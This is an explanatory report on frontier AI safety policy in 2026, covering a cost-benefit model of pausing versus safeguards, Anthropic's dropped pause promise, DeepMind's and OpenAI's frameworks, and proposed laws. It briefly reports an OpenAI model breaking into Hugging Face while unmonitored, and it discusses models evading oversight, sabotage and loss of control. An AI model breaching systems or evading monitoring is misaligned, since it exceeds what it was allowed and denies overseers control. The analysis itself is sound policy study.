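Developers responded to uncertainty by adding safeguards and rarely paused. This can be reasonable, but not in every case.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can seriously help people carry out large attacks. If it can, and the company releases it without added safeguards, there is a 1% chance of an attack in the next three months that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is 0.2 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $200 million. Safeguards cost $30 million over the period and prevent 90% of the damage if they are good, or 30% if they are weak. Pausing for three months prevents all of the damage but costs $400 million in lost sales and lost ground to competitors.

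The table adds the company's cost to the expected damage, in millions of dollars. Its last column gives the total for a company that is 90% sure the model is dangerous.

| Choice | Cost to the company | Total if 20% sure | Total if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no new safeguards | 0 | 200 | 900 |
| Release with good safeguards | 30 | 50 | 120 |
| Release with weak safeguards | 30 | 170 | 660 |
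| Pause for three months | 400 | 400 | 400 |

If the company sees a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, good safeguards are easily the best choice and a pause is the worst. Good safeguards are worth their price even at a 4% chance, which is the argument for activating them as a precaution. With these numbers, a pause never beats good safeguards, because even if the model were certain to be dangerous, the safeguards would leave only $100 million of expected damage for a pause to prevent.

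If the company has only weak safeguards, pausing becomes the better choice once it is more than about 53% sure, since 30 + 700 × 0.53 is roughly 400. If the damage would be $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, releasing with weak safeguards when the company is 20% sure costs $1,430 million in total, and the company should pause without waiting for more evidence.

The cost of the pause matters as much. Much of the $400 million comes from losing ground to competitors who keep going. If they all paused too and the cost fell to $100 million, a company with weak safeguards should pause at 20%, or at anything above 10%.

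The calculation also assumes that the company cares about damage to strangers as much as about its own money. If it counted only a tenth of that damage, it would not buy the good safeguards at 20%, because they would cost $30 million and prevent only $18 million of the damage it counts. It would have to count about a sixth of the damage to buy them, and nearly 60% to choose a pause over weak safeguards at 90%. A company can therefore be sincere about precautions and still be very unlikely to pause.

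Real safeguards use computing power and can also restrict legitimate use. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Even so, a company that adds safeguards still gets research results, which it would not get from a paused job.

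The example assumes all harm ends after three months, but the theft of model weights is permanent, so weak security could cause many times the damage of a single quarter. Waiting for better security is therefore easier to justify than waiting for a better classifier, because a company can replace a classifier while the model is on sale. This is consistent with Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, mainly to protect the weights it would produce.

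## Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the proposals for shared rules

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. As a result, no written rule obliged it to delay its next model that November. The company still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI governance research institute, say that Anthropic's old policy started from strong protections, which the company could lower if its rivals had weaker ones. They say the new policy starts from weaker protections, and Anthropic adds stronger ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

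| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promise to pause without adequate safeguards, with an escape clause | No promise |
| Security beyond ASL-3 | ASL-4, meant to stop theft by states | A similar level (RAND's SL4), as a recommendation to the industry |
| AI research thresholds | Automating an entry-level researcher's work, then a dramatic acceleration of progress | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
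| Duty at the research threshold | An "affirmative case" that Anthropic has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap |
| Dangers covered | CBRN weapons and AI research, with hacking under assessment | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, and sabotage by a model |
| New publications | None | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

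Anthropic changed its AI research threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below it. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic). Two weeks later it dropped that threshold. The timing is weak evidence of evasion, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and had promised similar reports for more capable models. But a model that can replace a junior researcher no longer crosses an AI research threshold at Anthropic.

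The company also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all mention of hacking, without explaining why. Williams and Freund guess that it had come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, the timing was unlucky, because by Amodei's account Anthropic began holding back Claude Mythos that same month over concerns about hacking.

Risk Reports cover every public model, and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic must assess the total risk, explain why it is going ahead, and describe any gap between its own protections and those it recommends to the industry. If it goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Neither voted on a release in 2025. Outside review is required only if Anthropic has heavily redacted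 the report and the model could automate or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams.

The Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to find an automated way of attacking Anthropic's own systems that works better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic grades its own progress in public, and it calls the goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, including one to launch ambitious research projects on security. It then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

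Anthropic then made three smaller revisions by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not just in researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

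### Anthropic's own scorecard

Anthropic had hoped the old policy would make the company build protections in time, lead rivals to adopt similar rules, create agreement about risk whenever a model crossed a threshold, and prepare the ground for governments to help with protections that no company could build alone. It counted the first two as successes.

The case for the first is good. Anthropic developed its classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard and found the cost reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave his own views on the day of its release. Blocking jailbreaks required cooperation from engineers, customer support staff and cloud partners who all had other priorities, and he thought they cooperated because of the written standard. He was less satisfied with the security half of ASL-3. Staff understood the standard differently, and much of the effort went into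 a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He was also unsure whether blocking jailbreaks on such a narrow set of topics had been worth so much work.

On the second hope, Anthropic said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had such a policy. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies, although California and New York let the companies set their own thresholds.

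Anthropic judged that the other two hopes had failed. It had little evidence to show governments and other developers, because its test results fell in the "zone of ambiguity". Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic said it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

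The scorecard leaves out the promise to pause. Anthropic judged that its safeguards were ready when it applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution, so it could not report whether it would have kept the promise.

### Losing ground by pausing alone

Karnofsky gives three main reasons for removing the promise. He thinks a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors for little benefit, that no company can build the strongest protections by itself in the time available, and that a rule with severe consequences discourages a company from admitting that the rule applies.

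On the first, he argued that some developers close behind Anthropic would welcome a pause as a chance to overtake it. Politicians would think the company alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thought a proposal for everyone to slow down is most believable when it comes from the company in front. He accepted that pausing alone might sometimes be right, but doubted that anyone could write down the right conditions in advance.

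Critics replied that a company is cautious only if it acts cautiously, and that if Anthropic keeps pace with the least careful developer, it is no longer clear what the world gains from having Anthropic in front. Williams and Freund added that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. They doubted that a Risk Report would do the same, even if it called the risk unacceptable while defending a release.

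The events of 2026 suggest that a short pause need not make a developer fall behind. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months and delayed pretraining by six weeks, and it was still among the leading developers at the end of the year. But Karnofsky was worried about much longer pauses. He said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years, and he thought meeting the old security requirements might then take a pause of years. Nobody has tried a pause that long. Anthropic could have promised a pause of limited length, say three months, which would have set the company back much less and still given outsiders a commitment to hold it to.

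### Protections that one company cannot build

For the second premise, Anthropic cited RAND's finding that its highest security level, SL5, was "currently not possible". That finding does not establish the premise, because the next standard Anthropic had to meet, the old ASL-4 security standard, corresponds to the lower SL4, according to Williams and Freund. Karnofsky's argument did cover that standard. He saw no way to protect the weights from state programmes on the expected timetable without pausing or prioritising security so heavily that progress would slow almost as much.

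That argument is about the burden of complying, which the old policy was meant to impose. Under an if-then rule, a company that cannot secure a model in time must wait. The second premise therefore supports dropping the rule only if the first is also true and waiting would do more harm than good.

Karnofsky also wanted to change the targets because, in his experience, a goal motivates staff when it is ambitious but within reach, as the jailbreak goal was. When a goal is far out of reach, people argue about what it means or spend effort on the wrong things. The Roadmap follows from this sensible account of how companies work, but Anthropic decides what is within reach, and the only penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment. Karnofsky acknowledged that people inside the company disagreed about whether the Roadmap would push them as hard as the threat of delay had.

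Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have kept more promises that were within its power. It could have committed to minimum staff or spending for the Roadmap, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They credited it for a new promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective protections, provided the cost is similar.

### Thresholds a company would rather not declare

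The third premise is that if declaring a crossing means a pause, everyone who writes the assessment has a reason to find that the model falls short of the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky thought staff could describe the risk more candidly in a Risk Report because no conclusion would force the company to stop.

He is probably right about the incentive, but the admission is awkward for Anthropic. If the old rule put pressure on its judgement, outsiders should be more doubtful of its findings under that rule, including the one about Opus 4.6 two weeks before the rewrite. Anthropic dealt with this pressure by reducing what was at stake in the judgement. It could instead have given the judgement to somebody else, and version 3.2 went a little way towards this by giving the Trust a say in outside reviews.

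Williams and Freund considered whether Anthropic should have kept the promise and used its escape clause when necessary. They objected that this would tempt the company to argue that its own addition to the risk was small. That incentive remains under version 3.0, which also allows Anthropic to go ahead on this basis, although the board and the Trust must now approve it.

Some critics asked why Anthropic did not wait until it needed the escape clause. Karnofsky answered that teams already had to know whether to work towards the achievable goals or the unreachable ones. Waiting would have had one advantage for the public, because the 2025 text required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk when it invoked the clause. By changing the rule early, Anthropic avoided having to make that statement when it would have drawn the most attention. It must still explain in a Risk Report any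 decision to go ahead with a high-risk model, and say what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the new policy but came round to it. They thought a company should be open about its limits instead of leaving in place a promise it would not honor, and they had never thought a pause likely. They concluded that if the real problem is that no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should press much harder for regulation, and they judged that its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning required.

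### What the promise had been worth

The angriest dispute was over whether Anthropic had promised anything. Critics said its employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and that some people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies, and that he had always expected a first attempt to change a lot. But he wished the original had not given so strong an impression of a commitment to act alone.

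Some of the disagreement arises because Anthropic changed the escape clause. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. People who remember a nearly unconditional promise are correctly remembering that text. In October 2024, sixteen months before version 3.0, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

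Obsolete had made the same complaint in May 2025, after finding that Anthropic had dropped a promise to define ASL-4 in detail before reaching ASL-3. It asked what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at will, saying that the board has to approve changes after consulting the Trust. Obsolete pointed out that the Trust seemed to be behind schedule. It was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but six months later Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

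Anthropic followed its procedure and published each change, but the procedure did not prevent any of the four changes that loosened a requirement: the wider escape clause, the missing definition of ASL-4, the narrower rule on insiders and the end of the pause promise. Version 3.0 gives a more honest account of how much Anthropic would do alone, which helps anyone trying to predict its behaviour. Karnofsky's case that the world is safer without the promise rests almost entirely on the claim that long pauses by one company backfire, and there is still no evidence for or against that claim.

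### Google DeepMind's lower levels and OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2026, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic and added thresholds to its framework. The new Tracked Capability Levels sit below its Critical Capability Levels and are meant to catch risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches the tracked level for CBRN weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a CBRN attack.

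The more unusual of the new levels concerns the model's own behaviour. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further protections, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Anthropic and OpenAI used almost the same words in their precautionary findings, but Google DeepMind made them part of the level's definition, so doubt alone is enough to trigger the rule. Google DeepMind must then reassess the risk periodically, including from risky internal uses, and if the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

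In other respects the framework shares the weakness that Karnofsky described. It lets Google DeepMind count its security as adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used this test, they could all keep their security equally low without breaking their own rules. The company itself expects its recommended security levels to have "limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them. However, it raised its recommendation for the first biological threshold from RAND's SL2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

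OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework on 18 August, because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one rule already applies, which requires the new monitoring for any reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Tying the rule to a known model avoids that mistake, since nobody has to predict what a new model can do before monitoring starts.

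It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished the rewrite. It declared Astra Critical two weeks after the announcement. On 30 November it proposed shared standards for all developers, but did not mention the old framework or a replacement.

### OpenAI's proposal: thresholds measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed two principles. The first would limit how far AI can surpass people, though the limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. This is the kind of if-then rule Anthropic had given up, but it would apply to every developer.

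The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

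If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, since a model that gave every correct token 50% would score 2 and perfect prediction would score 1.

Unlike the tests in the existing policies, a single number like this keeps changing long after quiz scores have stopped rising, and nobody has to argue about what "significantly" means. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time as a first step, although it considers them commercially sensitive.

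Perplexity has drawbacks as a safety threshold. A model scores better on text it saw in training, so developers would need a shared set of passages that none of them had used. Their models also divide text into tokens differently, so the scores would have to be adjusted, for example by calculating them per character instead of per token. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which brings back some of the judgement that the number was meant to avoid. The proposal also gives no values, so somebody would have to decide which perplexity is dangerous.

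OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably watch what a model is doing. The idea builds on an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November, according to Anews. OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the first threshold had required each model to be at least as easy to monitor as the last, OpenAI could not have released Astra as it did.

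The proposal does not name anyone who would check the figures, judge the safeguards or act against a developer that ignored the result. OpenAI accepted that interpreting the standards would take some judgement. Without an outside body, each company would again make that judgement for itself.

### Amodei's proposal: thresholds in law

The same day, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would cover only the companies at the frontier. In September, in his first essay on pacing AI development, he had suggested checkpoints at which a model that reached a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could go further (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*). The new outline would let public authorities enforce such a rule. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the outline's five parts in some detail.

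- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
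- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

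A qualified agency would set the thresholds in the last part. Amodei suggested the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and did not propose specific values for the thresholds. He preferred capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. A cap would be easier to check, since regulators can count chips, but it would restrict safe large models and miss unsafe small ones. With capability thresholds, the agency would face the same ambiguous test results that Anthropic did, but it would not lose sales by deciding that a model had crossed a threshold.

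The waiting period is the most precise of the five and is meant to keep people involved when AI systems help design their successors. Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. During that time, it can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

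Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. As an optimistic case, he supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI systems were improving themselves. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even the longer waits may slow progress by less than that, because the previous model can keep helping with research in the meantime. Regulators would also have to separate safety research from capability research, and much work on training methods serves both.

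### The bill Anthropic had already drafted

Amodei's outline is much stronger than a draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from 5 November, describes the bill's system, in which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. They would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

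The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

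| | OpenAI's proposal | Amodei's outline | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold | Outside tests, a waiting period, and safety that keeps up with capability | Tests, published safety plans and regular outside review |
| How to measure the trigger | Perplexity with other evaluations | Thresholds set by an agency | Foreseeable deaths, injuries or damage |
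| Who could stop a model | Not stated | Regulators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What they could stop | Progress beyond the threshold | Training, internal use or release | Release or use |

The draft bill would apply when a disaster is forecast, whereas the capability thresholds in the other two are meant to apply well before that point. If a developer could not rule out that a model would help novices make weapons, as with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model would have triggered Anthropic's old policy but probably not this bill, because a court would want evidence of a near-term danger.

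The two texts also differ on state laws. The draft would override some of those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas, as quoted by Mowshowitz. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed the new rules. The draft was early, and Anthropic may since have changed its mind.

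### Who would be bound

Some critics wanted more caution than Amodei's outline offered. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Casar responded to the essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Mowshowitz supported most of the outline but doubted that its rules would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. He noted that Anthropic already writes one safety document for California's law and follows another, and that a less scrupulous developer could satisfy a reporting rule with very little. He also thought that the evaluators now working inside the companies had less access than promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

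Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first applies only to a pause that leaves them out. His other objections, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely, would apply to any pause.

For now, both proposals depend on voluntary participation. Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments and argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that fails to comply could endanger the public. Donald Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). To address that risk, Amodei proposes blocking exports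 of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with remote access to data centres, so that American companies have time to be careful.

An American law would solve the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the promise to pause, but only among American companies. It would not cover Chinese developers, and people would then argue that the United States, rather than a single company, should go ahead before a less careful rival does.
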